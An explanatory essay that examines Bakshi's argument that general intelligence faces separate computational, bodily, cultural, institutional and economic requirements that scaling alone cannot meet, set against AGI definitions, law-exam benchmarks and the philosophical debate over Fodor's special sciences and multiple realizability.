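# Does general intelligence have requirements that scaling alone cannot meet? The argument from irreducible levels of description

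## What does the claim say, and what do its terms mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine whose abilities would be about as broad as a person's, rather than limited to a single task such as chess or translation. The leading AI companies have pursued it mainly by scaling, which means building larger models, training them on more data and using more computing power ("compute"). The scaling hypothesis holds that this will be enough, perhaps with ordinary refinements of method. Critics have usually replied that one particular ingredient is missing, such as a body or a grasp of cause and effect. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, argues more broadly that general intelligence must meet requirements of several different kinds (computational, bodily, cultural, institutional, economic) and that progress on one kind does not bring progress on the others.

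Law illustrates the disagreement. *Investigating LLM's Problem Solving Capability* (2026), a short review, reports that ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5 earned about a C+ on blind-graded exams at the University of Minnesota Law School. OpenAI reported that GPT-4, the successor to GPT-3.5, reached roughly the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) reports that a model answered every question correctly on an official American law-school admission test. *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* (Toohey, 2026) describes a Stanford study in which sixteen law professors wrote answers to 40 contract-law questions and then judged answers blind. They preferred language models' answers to their colleagues' in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons.

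It is a separate question whether such a model could take part in a legal system, and whether a larger one would come closer. Bakshi answers that a system trained on precedent has the products of legal practice but has not engaged in the practice. It has not decided disputes, written opinions that later courts cite and distinguish, or developed doctrine by doing so. On this view, a larger model trained on more judgments would have more of these products but still would not have engaged in the practice.

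A defender of scaling can reply that the climb from C+ to a perfect score is what one would expect if scale were working, and that no model has decided a dispute because none has been appointed to do so. A law graduate about to join the bar has not practised either, and few would infer that the graduate is unable to. But exams do leave out a good deal, including, according to the same review, strategic judgment, dealings with clients and ethical decisions. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the top human scores on four objective-format Indian law exams, yet on written papers for advocates five graders marked it below the human candidate in eleven of fifteen comparisons. The gap was widest on procedure and leading cases, and very small on advocacy and ethics. Because the paper tested 2025 models, its result is better evidence about how much exam format matters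 than about what current systems can do.

Some of this dispute is factual. A surprising amount of it turns on what the parties mean by "general intelligence" and "scaling".

### Three ways to define general intelligence

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) argues that the best-known definitions of AGI measure different quantities, and that the same system can count as AGI under one definition but not under another.

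The most abstract is a formula. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, began from ten definitions that psychologists had given of human intelligence and distilled them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then made it exact:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The agent, π, is formally a rule that takes the whole history of observations, rewards and past actions and gives a probability for each possible next action. An environment, μ, responds to each action with an observation and a reward. Chess is an environment, and in principle so is a legal career. E is the set of all environments whose behaviour, including any randomness, a computer program can specify and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is π's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov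 complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it on some fixed reference computer. Each environment's weight, 2 to the power −K(μ), halves with every extra bit, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. Υ, the sum of these weighted rewards over E, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Legg and Hutter illustrate the formula with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Its V is very high for chess, but chess is only one environment and has a small weight because it is fairly complex. Deep Blue scores almost nothing in other environments, so its Υ is very low. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher. The formula is a definition, and any practical test could only approximate Υ because no program can compute K in general.

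The formula does not restrict how the agent works internally. A body or a legal office matters only to the extent that it raises V. A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score by weighing every environment in E against its experience so far and picking the action with the best expected future reward. No machine can carry out that calculation, so AIXI does not prove that compute is enough. It does mean that the definition includes no bodily or institutional requirements, and anyone who wants to add them needs to argue for them.

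François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can reach any level of skill with unlimited built-in knowledge or training data. Playing chess well shows that a person is good at learning, since people have to learn the game, but a program can play well without being good at learning. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills over a range of tasks, taking into account priors (what the system starts with), experience (how much practice it gets) and generalization difficulty. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice on tasks not known in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

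Generalization difficulty also has a formula. Take the shortest program that performs best in training and the shortest program that performs well enough in the test. The difficulty is the share of the second program's length that one would still have to supply if one already had the first:

$$GD = \frac{H(\text{test solution} \mid \text{training solution})}{H(\text{test solution})}$$

H, like K above, is the length of a shortest program. The value is 0 when the training solution already passes the test, and it approaches 1 when the test requires an almost entirely new solution. On this account, a perfect exam score means little unless we know how much similar material the model was trained on. Lawyers raise the same worry when they say that models effectively take the bar exam open-book, while people take it closed-book. Chollet does not present this as the only correct definition of intelligence.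 A later commentary, *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), doubts that the everyday notion reduces to learning efficiency but accepts that such efficiency is one sign of intelligence.

Forecasters need a standard they can check, so they compare machines with people. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores AI systems against it from 0 to 100% with batteries of tests drawn from human psychometrics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets a harder standard: a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The definition on the forecasting site Metaculus is too strict for some purposes because it includes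 robotics, as 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out, and too lax for others because it includes nothing about pursuing goals over long periods.

One such definition, which bears directly on the legal case, comes from the survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Respondents were asked when unaided machines would accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and were told to ignore aspects of tasks in which being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as acceptance as a jury member. Bakshi's idea of participation in institutions includes this kind of social standing. A respondent who predicts an early date may therefore not disagree with a reader who accepts Bakshi's institutional requirement.

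Whether current systems count as AGI depends on the definition. Aguilera Briones took the claim that they are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and tested it against the main families of definition. The claim held only under a definition based on task performance. The exercise used sources from 2024 and 2025, and one person did all the scoring.

Bakshi's own working definition of general intelligence is the capacity to acquire and deploy competencies in any domain of tasks, "given sufficient time and information". It borrows from Legg and Hutter and from Chollet, but the last phrase drops much of what Chollet cared about, because Chollet counts the experience a system needs against it. Under Bakshi's definition, a system that learns slowly from an enormous body of data can still qualify, which is roughly how defenders of scaling expect to reach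 general intelligence. Bakshi uses "constraint" to mean a structural property without which a system would fail this definition in some non-trivial class of domains.

### Levels of description

A physicist can describe a banknote by its mass, its material and the wavelengths its inks absorb, and can predict what happens when someone drops or burns it. An economist describes the same banknote as money, which people accept in payment because they expect others to accept it in turn. Economists also have generalizations about money, such as that prices tend to rise when its quantity grows much faster than the supply of goods. These generalizations hold for coins and for entries in a bank's database too, though both have little in common physically with a banknote.

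A level of description is a vocabulary of this sort, with its own kinds (polymer, money) and its own generalizations. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1974 that sciences such as economics and psychology do not reduce to physics, and Bakshi extends that argument to the requirements for intelligence. Bakshi uses four main levels, each tied to a discipline: a computational level (AI research), an evolutionary and developmental level (anthropology), a normative and procedural level (law) and an incentive-theoretic level (economics). For example, a model might print the exact text of a valid court judgment. The two texts are the same string of symbols at the computational level, but at the normative and procedural level only the original is a judgment, because it came from a court with jurisdiction.

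Bakshi's levels span whole sciences, as physics and economics do, and differ from the three levels David Marr used in studying vision. Marr's levels are three questions about a single information-processing system. For a machine that counts banknotes, the questions are what it computes and why (a total, because the bank needs one), what procedure it uses (such as adding in decimal columns or in binary), and what hardware it runs on (gears or circuits). All three answers concern the one machine, and none involves inflation or the law that makes the notes legal tender. Bakshi warns that the argument fails if a reader substitutes Marr's sense of "level", which is an easy mistake because "computational" is also the name of Marr's top level.

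### How a language model is trained, and where compute goes

A large language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion. Developers set these values in stages. In pretraining, the model receives a passage of text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts each parameter slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable, and repeats this step over an enormous body of text. Predicting the next word in a court judgment well depends on regularities in how judges write and argue, so the parameters come to reflect those regularities even though nobody programs any law into the model.

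In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and receives a score for each. The score may come from people who compare answers, from a second model that imitates their preferences, or from an automatic check, such as whether code runs. The training program then makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers use this stage to train models to write out long reasoning before they answer and to use tools in tasks with many steps. An argument about systems that only absorb a fixed body of text does not automatically apply to models trained this way.

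Developers can therefore add compute in three places. They can pretrain a larger model on more text, run more reinforcement learning on more problems with more attempts at each, or let the finished model reason at greater length or produce several answers to choose from. Ku's experiments on the law-school admission test give some idea of the effect of the third. Removing the written reasoning lowered the accuracy of frontier models by up to 8 percentage points, mostly on logical reasoning, while sampling several answers made no meaningful difference. Distilled models, which are trained to imitate a stronger model, wrote out reasoning in the same format, but their accuracy still levelled off far below that of frontier models. A scoring model that picked the best of five answers closed part of the gap. On this test, at least, compute at the time of use added to what training had supplied but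 did not replace it.

"Scaling" covers all three places. Evidence that one of them no longer yields gains, for example that pretraining on more text now helps little, would not show that scaling as a whole no longer yields gains.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Arguments about the limits of AI often slide between four claims:

- AGI is impossible.
- Present architectures cannot reach it, however large they grow.
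- Scaling alone cannot reach it.
- High benchmark scores do not show that it is near.

If AGI is impossible, neither present architectures nor scaling will produce it. But the failure of scaling alone would not show that AGI is impossible, or even that the present architecture (the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models) is inadequate. The same architecture might be enough once someone put it in a robot or gave it years of work inside an institution. The claim about benchmarks is different because it concerns evidence. AGI could be a year away, and the tests could still be poor grounds for thinking so if they sample only some of what general intelligence requires.

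Bakshi asserts the last two claims but not the first, stating that the preprint does not argue that AGI is impossible. Bakshi also makes no prediction about whether or when AGI will arrive. The preprint describes constraints that current architectures do not address, but Bakshi leaves open whether training on images and other media could connect a model's symbols to the world, and grants that neural networks may yet learn causal reasoning.

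Bakshi describes the scaling hypothesis as allowing for architectural refinements along the way, so someone who accepts it can agree that scaling alone will fall short. The two sides disagree about a stronger claim in the same preprint, that no single architectural advance can produce AGI either. Someone could accept even that claim and still expect scale combined with several successive advances to be enough.

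## What did Fodor show about the special sciences?

Bakshi builds on Fodor's *Special Sciences* (1974), which attacked a view then common among philosophers of science, that every true theory in a special science (any science other than fundamental physics) will eventually reduce to physics. Fodor suspected that many people accepted this view because they confused it with the much weaker claim that everything the special sciences study is physical. He accepted the weaker claim but argued that reduction does not follow from it. He also pointed out that, oddly, anyone who expects reduction should expect a special science to disappear as it becomes more successful.

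### What reduction would require

*Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"* (Millikan, 2021) gives an easy case from cookery. Cooks know that baking soda bubbles when mixed with something sour. A chemist identifies baking soda with sodium bicarbonate, the sour taste with hydrogen ions, and the gas in the bubbles with carbon dioxide. Chemistry implies that sodium bicarbonate and hydrogen ions react to give off carbon dioxide, so the cooks' law follows from chemistry plus the three identifications.

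Fodor put the general pattern into a schema:

$$
\begin{aligned}
S_1x &\rightarrow S_2x && \text{(law of the special science)}\\
S_1x &\rightleftharpoons P_1x && \text{(bridge law)}\\
S_2x &\rightleftharpoons P_2x && \text{(bridge law)}\\
P_1x &\rightarrow P_2x && \text{(law of physics)}
\end{aligned}
$$

S₁ and S₂ are kinds in the special science, and P₁ and P₂ are kinds in physics. The top line means roughly that every S₁ event brings about an S₂ event. A bridge law links a kind in one science to a kind in the other, as the chemist's identifications do. The top line follows from the three lower ones, because any S₁ event is a P₁ event, which brings about a P₂ event, which is an S₂ event. A whole science reduces to physics if all its laws do. The reduction may go through intermediate sciences, with psychology reducing to neurology, neurology to biochemistry, and so on down.

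Bridge laws in this schema must meet two conditions. Because they are laws, they must hold in every case that could arise, not only in those that have arisen so far. The terms on both sides must also name natural kinds, by which Fodor meant, roughly, the kinds that a science's own laws are about. Many true descriptions don't name a natural kind. For example, many events consist of something being moved to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, but no science has a law about such events as a group. Fodor admitted that he was explaining "kind" in terms of "law", and that the notion of a law is just as unclear.

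### Gresham's law and the physics of money

Fodor's main example was Gresham's law, the economic rule that bad money drives out good. Todorović and Bregant (2025) give the standard version in *Sacrificing Natural Kinds*. If two coins have the same face value but one contains more valuable metal, people spend the cheaper coin and hoard the other, so the hoarded coin drops out of circulation.

In the schema, S₁ is a monetary exchange under the conditions of Gresham's law, and S₂ is the disappearance of the better money. A physicist who wants to reduce the law needs a physical kind, P₁, that covers all such exchanges. Fodor observed that some exchanges involve strings of wampum (shell beads once used as money in North America), some involve dollar bills, and some involve signing a check. The physics of passing someone a string of shells has nothing interesting in common with the physics of ink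 drying on paper. The physicist can offer only a disjunction, a list of alternatives joined by "or": a transfer of shell beads of a certain sort, or of printed paper, or an ink mark of a certain shape, or something else.

The list cannot serve as P₁. It could be compiled only by going through the cases one at a time, and no law of physics is about things that are either shell beads or ink marks. It would also have to cover every monetary system that could exist, so it has no natural end. A physicist who compiled the list in 1974 would have left out balances on mobile phones, but economists did not need a new concept of payment when those balances appeared.

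Fodor thought that joining smaller laws with "or" would not rescue the reduction. Even if a separate physical law linked the exchange of each form of money to the right outcome, he thought the combined statement would not be a law. It is a law that sunlight on green plants makes carbohydrates, and it is a law that friction makes heat, but it is hardly a law that either sunlight on green plants or friction makes either carbohydrates or heat.

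Philosophers call a higher-level kind, such as money, multiply realizable when it can consist of many different lower-level kinds. Hilary Putnam had already made the point about pain in 1967, when he doubted that mammals, reptiles and molluscs share a single physical state whenever they are in pain. Fodor did not present his reasons as a proof, and he allowed that monetary exchanges might turn out to match a physical kind, though it would be "an accident on a cosmic scale".

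### What Fodor kept

Each particular payment is still a physical event, such as one person handing beads to another. Token physicalism is the view that every particular event is physical, and it can be true even if "payment" matches no kind in physics. Fodor accepted token physicalism and kept physics as the basic science. He rejected only the requirement that kinds in the special sciences correspond to kinds in physics.

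Fodor replaced the classical schema with one that allows bridge statements to have a list on the physical side. A separate physical law connects each item on the list to some outcome, and these laws explain how events come to fit the higher-level law. Fodor thought the main point of reduction was to find the physical mechanisms by which events conform to the laws of the special sciences. Finding them does not require a physical kind that matches each higher-level one.

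The looser scheme also explains why special-science laws have exceptions. Under the classical schema, a special-science law follows from bridge laws and physical laws, so it could have exceptions only if some of those laws did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* retells an example from the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, in which an American pedestrian sees a car crash, runs to a phone and dials 9 and then 1. Anyone who knows what she saw and what she intends can predict that she will dial 1 again, but a record of her muscle contractions so far would not support that prediction. Now suppose that her hand cramps. The psychological generalization fails, physiology explains why, and no law of physics is broken. On Fodor's account, her intention was on this occasion a physical state that no law connects to any of the physical events that count as dialling.

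Economists could avoid exceptions to their laws by writing a separate law for every physical form of money. But they would then lose the generalizations about money that economics is meant to provide.

Fodor argued that even if brains were on the outside and neurons were easy to observe, we still would not know which neural events to group together. If quite different neural structures can do the same psychological job, neurology does not contain the kinds that psychology needs. On this view, there are special sciences "because of the way the world is put together", and better instruments would not remove the need for them.

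### Machines that think without neurons

Fodor expected psychology to resist reduction to neurology for the same reasons. He thought it increasingly likely that automata could satisfy the predicates of psychology without satisfying any neurological predicates. For example, a machine might believe it was raining despite having no neurons. Following Putnam, he added that if one such system is possible, vast numbers are, because equivalent automata can be made out of practically anything. Progress in computer simulation could therefore refute the classical doctrine, though Fodor joked that nobody had meant it to be refuted by Newell, Shaw and Simon, three pioneers of AI programming in the 1950s.

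Fodor's paper rejects reduction partly because machines with a psychology are probably possible. It does not discuss whether a failure of reduction limits what engineers can build.

### Is Gresham's law a good example?

Todorović and Bregant think that Gresham's law was a bad example for Fodor to choose. They argue that the law depends on coins made of metal, and they illustrate this with an episode from the 1390s. The Duchess of Brabant set up a mint near the territory of her rival, the Count of Flanders, and had it strike coins that looked like his but contained slightly less metal. Most people could not tell the coins apart, but experts could, and they profited by melting the Count's coins and recasting them as the Duchess's. Shells and paper cannot be melted and recast in this way. Since all metals share a physical description (some of their electrons move freely), Todorović and Bregant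 conclude that Gresham's law has one physical realizer, and that it looks multiply realizable only because people leave its background conditions unstated.

The history is a fair correction to Fodor, who wrote that whether the physical descriptions have anything in common is "entirely irrelevant" to the truth of such generalizations. The material evidently does matter to whether anyone can profit by recasting coins. The conclusion is less convincing. As Todorović and Bregant state the law, people store the better money away, which doesn't require melting it. After the United States issued paper greenbacks in 1862, people in much of the country paid in paper and kept their gold, so the bad money was not metal. Free electrons explain why metals conduct electricity, but not why one coin is worth more than another. That depends on market prices, which belong to economics. Fodor had also allowed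 for doubts about the example, saying that a reader who disliked Gresham's law could substitute any true generalization from any conceivable future economics.

Todorović and Bregant object more broadly that Fodor assumed, without argument, that the predicates of the special sciences name natural kinds. Sciences regularly use idealizations, such as frictionless planes, and classifications that partly reflect human interests. If the kinds economics uses are like these, they may be useful without being divisions in nature, and it is less surprising that no physical kinds match them. Todorović and Bregant still think that the special sciences keep a relative autonomy.

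### How common is multiple realization?

Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro question the premise itself in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016). Their doubts grew out of Shapiro's corkscrew example. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one differ physically, but not in a way that affects how they pull corks, so they are not two realizations of a corkscrew in any interesting sense. If two devices differ in the properties that matter, they may have so little in common that the only laws true of both are "numbingly dull", such as that all mousetraps can catch mice.

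Polger and Shapiro therefore set a strict test. Two systems must perform the same function in relevantly different ways, and the features that differ must help produce that shared function. They accept that camera eyes and compound eyes pass, but many favourite examples from neuroscience do not. In one, experimenters rerouted the visual input of developing ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The ferrets could still see, so two kinds of tissue seemed to perform the same function. But they were noticeably worse than normal ferrets at telling visual stimuli apart, so Polger and Shapiro deny that the function is the same.

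Polger and Shapiro's critics answer partly with biology. Ken Aizawa points to cases in which a change in one component offsets a change in another, leaving the overall result exactly the same. Mazviita Chirimuuta objects that the strict test would probably exclude many cases of robustness, in which an organism keeps a function even though its lower-level mechanisms have changed. Umut Baysan complains that the book concentrates on actual cases when many philosophers care about possible ones. Polger and Shapiro respond that claims about what is possible also need evidence, and that the best evidence would be many actual cases.

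Rosenberg (2001), in *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences*, noted that anyone who thinks multiple realization is rare loses the usual argument for the autonomy of special sciences such as psychology. Polger and Shapiro later answered that even if each mental state is identical to a brain state, psychologists can still discover causes in psychological terms, by finding what changes when a mental state changes.

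This dispute is about minds and brains, and its outcome has little bearing on whether money is multiply realizable, which is hard to deny under any reasonable test.

### Jade, and whether a mixed kind supports induction

Jaegwon Kim accepted in 1992 that kinds such as pain may have many physical realizers, and used this to argue against Fodor. His best-known example is jade, which is really two minerals with different chemical structures, jadeite and nephrite. If a geologist tests a thousand pieces of jade and all of them happen to be jadeite, the results give no reason to expect the same of nephrite. Philosophers call a kind projectible if finding that some members have a property gives at least a little reason to expect it of the next one. Jade is not projectible, and Kim argued that pain should not be either if it is one physical state in humans and quite another in octopuses.

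Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, explains the reasoning with a medical case. Suppose 50,000 records show that ibuprofen helps people with rheumatoid arthritis. Everyone in those records also has "arthritis or lupus". If that mixed category were projectible, the same records would support the claim that ibuprofen helps people with lupus, even though the records contain no information about lupus patients.

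Kim then argues that pain and the complete list of its physical realizers are either both proper scientific kinds or neither is, because the laws of nature don't allow pain to occur without one of its realizers, or a realizer without pain. If both are, the list can appear in a bridge law and Fodor's objection to reduction fails. If neither is, there is no science of pain in general, only sciences of human pain, octopus pain and so on, each of which might reduce separately. Millikan similarly holds that if psychological kinds are multiply realizable in this way, human, ape, Martian and robot psychology would necessarily be different sciences.

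In his sequel, *Special sciences: Still autonomous after all these years*, Fodor (1997) replied that pain differs from jade. Jade is just jadeite or nephrite, and nobody supposes that there are laws about jade as such. Pain has an open-ended range of possible realizers, and psychologists do suppose that there are laws about pain that hold across them. Psychology has to find out whether such laws exist, and Fodor thought the record of the special sciences was encouraging. He had no explanation of why such different mechanisms should produce the same regularities. Loewer (2009) took the title of *Why is there anything except physics?* from the question Fodor asked when he admitted this.

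Kim's argument does show that a mixed kind doesn't support induction merely because its list of realizers has a name. But some mixed kinds do seem to support it. Sixteenth-century writers noticed the link between the quantity of money and prices when American silver poured into Europe, and the same link appeared when governments printed too much paper money. A generalization learned from one realizer therefore held for a physically different one. The reason is fairly obvious in the case of money, since people accept new forms of payment only if they work like the old ones. Block concluded that much, but not all, of the anti-reductionist consensus survives Kim's criticism.

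Kim's suggestion of separate, local reductions has scientific precedent. Temperature is a textbook model of successful reduction, even though it is the average kinetic energy of molecules in a gas, something different in a solid, and something else in a plasma. Multiple realizability therefore doesn't prevent reduction if the bridge laws may apply to one domain at a time. But local reductions are less general, and if brains differ enough, the domains may shrink to single people at particular moments. Psychology would then include very little that applies to people in general.

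### Do the lower-level facts still explain?

Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, grants that higher-level kinds can be realized in many ways but asks why that should stop physics from explaining what they do. He discusses Putnam's example of a cubical peg, 15/16 of an inch on each side, that passes through a one-inch square hole but not through a round hole one inch across. Putnam held that the shapes explain this and that a description of the molecules is either no explanation or a terrible one. Sober replies that a long and tedious explanation is still an explanation, and that the peg's molecules, unlike its green paint, cause what happens.

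Smoking shows why the detail can matter. Suppose that cigarette smoke always contains one of two carcinogens, A₁ or A₂. The probability that a smoker gets cancer is then a weighted average:

$$
\Pr(\text{cancer} \mid \text{smoking}) = \Pr(\text{cancer} \mid A_1)\Pr(A_1 \mid \text{smoking}) + \Pr(\text{cancer} \mid A_2)\Pr(A_2 \mid \text{smoking})
$$

In a hypothetical case, if 80% of smokers inhale A₁, which gives them a 20% risk, and the rest inhale A₂, which gives them a 5% risk, the average risk is 17%. That figure is correct for the group but isn't the risk any individual smoker faces, so a doctor would want to know which substance a patient had inhaled. Sober thinks higher-level explanations offer breadth, lower-level ones offer depth, and the choice between them is a matter of taste.

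He then draws a conclusion that his opponents can hardly refuse. They generally agree that a system's physical properties at a given time fix its higher-level properties at that time. It follows that physics is causally complete:

$$
\Pr(\text{later event} \mid \text{physical facts now and higher-level facts now}) = \Pr(\text{later event} \mid \text{physical facts now})
$$

If someone knew all the physical facts, learning the economic or psychological ones would not change the odds of anything. But if they knew only the higher-level facts, learning the physical ones could change the odds, as the example of the smokers shows. Sober calls this "reductionism of a sort", and says it is not the sort that the multiple realizability argument was meant to refute.

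Fodor could accept most of this, since he had asked for physical mechanisms himself, but he and Sober disagree about laws. Sober can derive a higher-level law from the separate physical laws and the lists of realizers, and says this removes his sense of mystery. Fodor would not call the derivation a reduction, because the lists are not natural kinds. Sober answers that the law that water boils above 100°C also covers a list of cases: 101°C, 102°C and so on. In his later work, as Sober reports it, Fodor allowed a list into a bridge law only if the list also appears in laws at its own level. The list of temperatures meets this condition, but the list of kinds of money does not. Block considers the condition ineffective, because the physicist can add the missing statement to physics, and it will be just as necessary as the law it corresponds to.

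Defenders of the special sciences also reply that physics misses the pattern that the higher-level term picks out. Describing two payments as "beads or ink" does not identify what they have in common. Sober does not really contest this, but he objects that it changes the subject from what physics can explain to what it can describe.

### What is still accepted, and what is not

Physicalism combined with irreducible higher-level kinds is probably still the most popular position in English-speaking philosophy of mind. Some version of physicalism is widely accepted among philosophers of mind, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*. *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond* calls it the "received view" that we have special sciences because the things they explain are multiply realizable. The critics above do not propose to give up the special sciences,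 and Kim himself agreed that multiple realizability rules out a general reduction of psychology to a physical science, which is the reduction the 1974 paper argued against.

Fodor's argument is popular but still disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it was always a mistake to treat multiple realizability as decisive against every form of reduction. Philosophers disagree about how often minds are in fact multiply realizable, whether the kinds of the special sciences are natural kinds, and whether a set of local reductions is enough to count as reduction. They also disagree about what it means for a special science to be autonomous. Loewer complains that Fodor wavered between an epistemological reading, which is about what we can know and explain, and a metaphysical one, which is about what laws the world contains. The epistemological reading is much easier to defend, because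 even a complete physics might be useless to an economist who wanted to know why gold coins had vanished from the shops. The metaphysical reading needs economic laws that are in some sense additional to those of physics, and its defenders have to reconcile those laws with the causal completeness of physics, which Sober derived from the anti-reductionists' own assumptions.

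## What are the twenty-three constraints, and why are they held to be separate?

Bakshi lists twenty-three requirements for general intelligence and holds that no two are the same. In this view, for example, the ability to reason about causes is not ultimately the same requirement as the ability to learn from a culture. Fodor asked a similar question about the sciences, namely whether the kinds that economists and psychologists study match kinds in physics.

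Bakshi, who develops and implements AI systems professionally, worked alone on the preprint, a paper made public without waiting for peer review. Bakshi discloses using language models to search the literature, write the software for the figures, and rewrite the two sections on the method and the list.

### Four disciplines and four criteria

Bakshi examines each proposed requirement through four "lenses", the disciplines that correspond to the four levels. AI research describes what current systems can and cannot do. Anthropology, which for Bakshi includes the study of child development, covers how human abilities evolved and how children acquire them. Economics contributes the theory of how agents behave when they have private information and want different things.

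Bakshi's account of what it takes to live under rules draws on the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who held that laws must be general, public, clear, consistent, fairly stable, possible to obey, not retroactive, and enforced as written. Bakshi infers that an agent must be able to reason about each of these properties and act accordingly if it is to take part in a rule-governed setting rather than merely serve as a tool in it.

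Causal reasoning shows how the lenses work together. In AI research, Judea Pearl distinguished knowing that two things occur together from knowing what would happen if someone intervened. Developmental psychologists have found that children as young as two discover causes by manipulating objects. Courts ask whether the harm would have occurred without the defendant's action. In economics, Robert Lucas showed that a model fitted to past data can fail once a government changes its policy, because the change alters the behaviour that produced the data.

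General intelligence in Bakshi's sense covers every domain, so it needs any ability that both law and economics need. Evidence from the legal lens is less convincing when it concerns a status instead of an ability. For example, Bakshi favours embodiment partly because the law of battery presupposes someone with a body that others can harm. But a machine that nobody could injure might still fully understand the law of battery.

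Bakshi also uses speculative fiction to find candidate constraints, but never as evidence for them. For example, Adrian Tchaikovsky's novel *Children of Time*, in which a civilization of spiders gains and loses knowledge over many generations, anticipates the constraint on cultural transmission.

To stay on the list, a candidate must meet four criteria:

- Necessity: any general intelligence needs it, not only the human kind.
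- Independence: it is not another constraint under a different name.
- Level specificity: it belongs to an identifiable level of description.
- Evidence: at least two independent research traditions support it.

### From thirty candidates to twenty-three

Bakshi began with thirty candidates. Two of them, "idea tokenisation" and "compression", concerned how coarsely or finely an intelligence encodes information. A system could store every entry in a multiplication table or just the rule for multiplying, which is much shorter and also covers numbers outside the table. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, which gives the most weight to the shortest program that generates the data, describes both candidates, so Bakshi merged them into one constraint called representational granularity. Anyone who proposes a further merger has to show that the two constraints share a level and that neither yields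 generalizations that the other does not.

Bakshi made five mergers, which removed six candidates because one merger folded two into embodiment. Bakshi also dropped multi-agent coordination, since incentive compatibility and systemic coherence already covered it. The remaining twenty-three constraints fall into eight clusters. Italics mark the six that Bakshi examines in depth.

| Cluster | Constraints |
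|---|---|
| Cognitive architecture | Representational granularity (encoding concepts and mechanisms instead of surface patterns); attentional resource (directing limited attention over a lasting model of the world); *causal reasoning*; curiosity (exploring without outside reward) |
| Identity and continuity | Continuity of identity (persisting from one interaction to the next); self-model (representing oneself as a subject with a history); semantic stability (keeping meanings steady through social practice) |
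| Learning and knowledge | Narrative reasoning (organizing experience as stories); error correction (continuous, and from within); layered learning (new knowledge that reworks the old); *cultural transmission* |
| Social systems | Social intelligence (modelling other minds in live interaction); structured disagreement (dealing with organized challenge, including from opponents) |
| Institutional systems | *Institutional intelligence*; interpretation (giving meaning to texts within shared norms); systemic coherence (maintaining shared meaning and oversight across a network) |
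| Economics and evolution | Evolutionary dynamics (robustness that comes from natural selection); *incentive compatibility* |
| Human foundations | *Embodiment*; emotion and valuation (preferences that arise from feeling); intrinsic goal formation (goals that come from within) |
| Environment and context | *Symbol grounding*; time horizon (planning over decades) |

The constraints are of different kinds. Curiosity is a trait that an engineer could try to build, whereas evolutionary dynamics is mostly a fact about how human minds came to exist. An exact copy of a human brain assembled in a laboratory would have whatever robustness selection gave the original without having gone through selection, and it is hard to see what the copy would still lack.

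### Six constraints and five bridges

Bakshi orders the six main constraints from the lowest level to the highest. Each is linked to the next by a "bridge", a short argument that progress on the lower constraint does not carry over to the higher one. The name is unfortunate, because Fodor's bridge laws connect two sciences, while Bakshi's bridges are arguments that a connection is missing. A hypothetical machine doctor makes the steps between levels easier to follow.

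Symbol grounding, the lowest rung, requires that a system's symbols connect to things in the world and not only to one another. Stevan Harnad, who named the problem in 1990, compared an ungrounded system to a Chinese dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more symbols. Even if the machine doctor's symbols for "fever" and "infection" are tied to real patients, it might know only that the two tend to occur together, and not what lowering the fever would do to the infection. Causal reasoning is also possible without grounding, since a mathematician can work out the effects of an intervention on variables X and Y that stand for nothing.

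The next constraint, causal reasoning, requires a system to answer questions about interventions and about what would have happened otherwise, which statistical associations alone cannot settle. A machine could predict the effect of every drug without error and still lack a childhood spent touching, moving and getting hurt. According to the theories Bakshi relies on, such experiences shape which concepts and values an agent forms.

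Embodiment is the requirement that such a physical history and its limits form part of the agent's thinking. But a doctor with an ideal body who had never learned from anyone would have to rediscover medicine alone. Bakshi cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that human intelligence belongs largely to a "collective brain" and describes small, isolated populations that lost technologies their ancestors had.

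Cultural transmission requires a system to take part in how each generation inherits, reinterprets and extends what earlier ones knew. Bakshi separates this from institutions because each can exist without the other. Healers can pass remedies down for centuries without a hospital or a licensing board, and a hospital can keep running without training anyone.

Institutional intelligence requires taking part in the rules, norms and organizations that let people solve problems no individual could. The machine doctor might follow every hospital procedure but never suspect that a patient is hiding how much he drinks, or that a colleague orders unnecessary tests because the hospital pays for each one.

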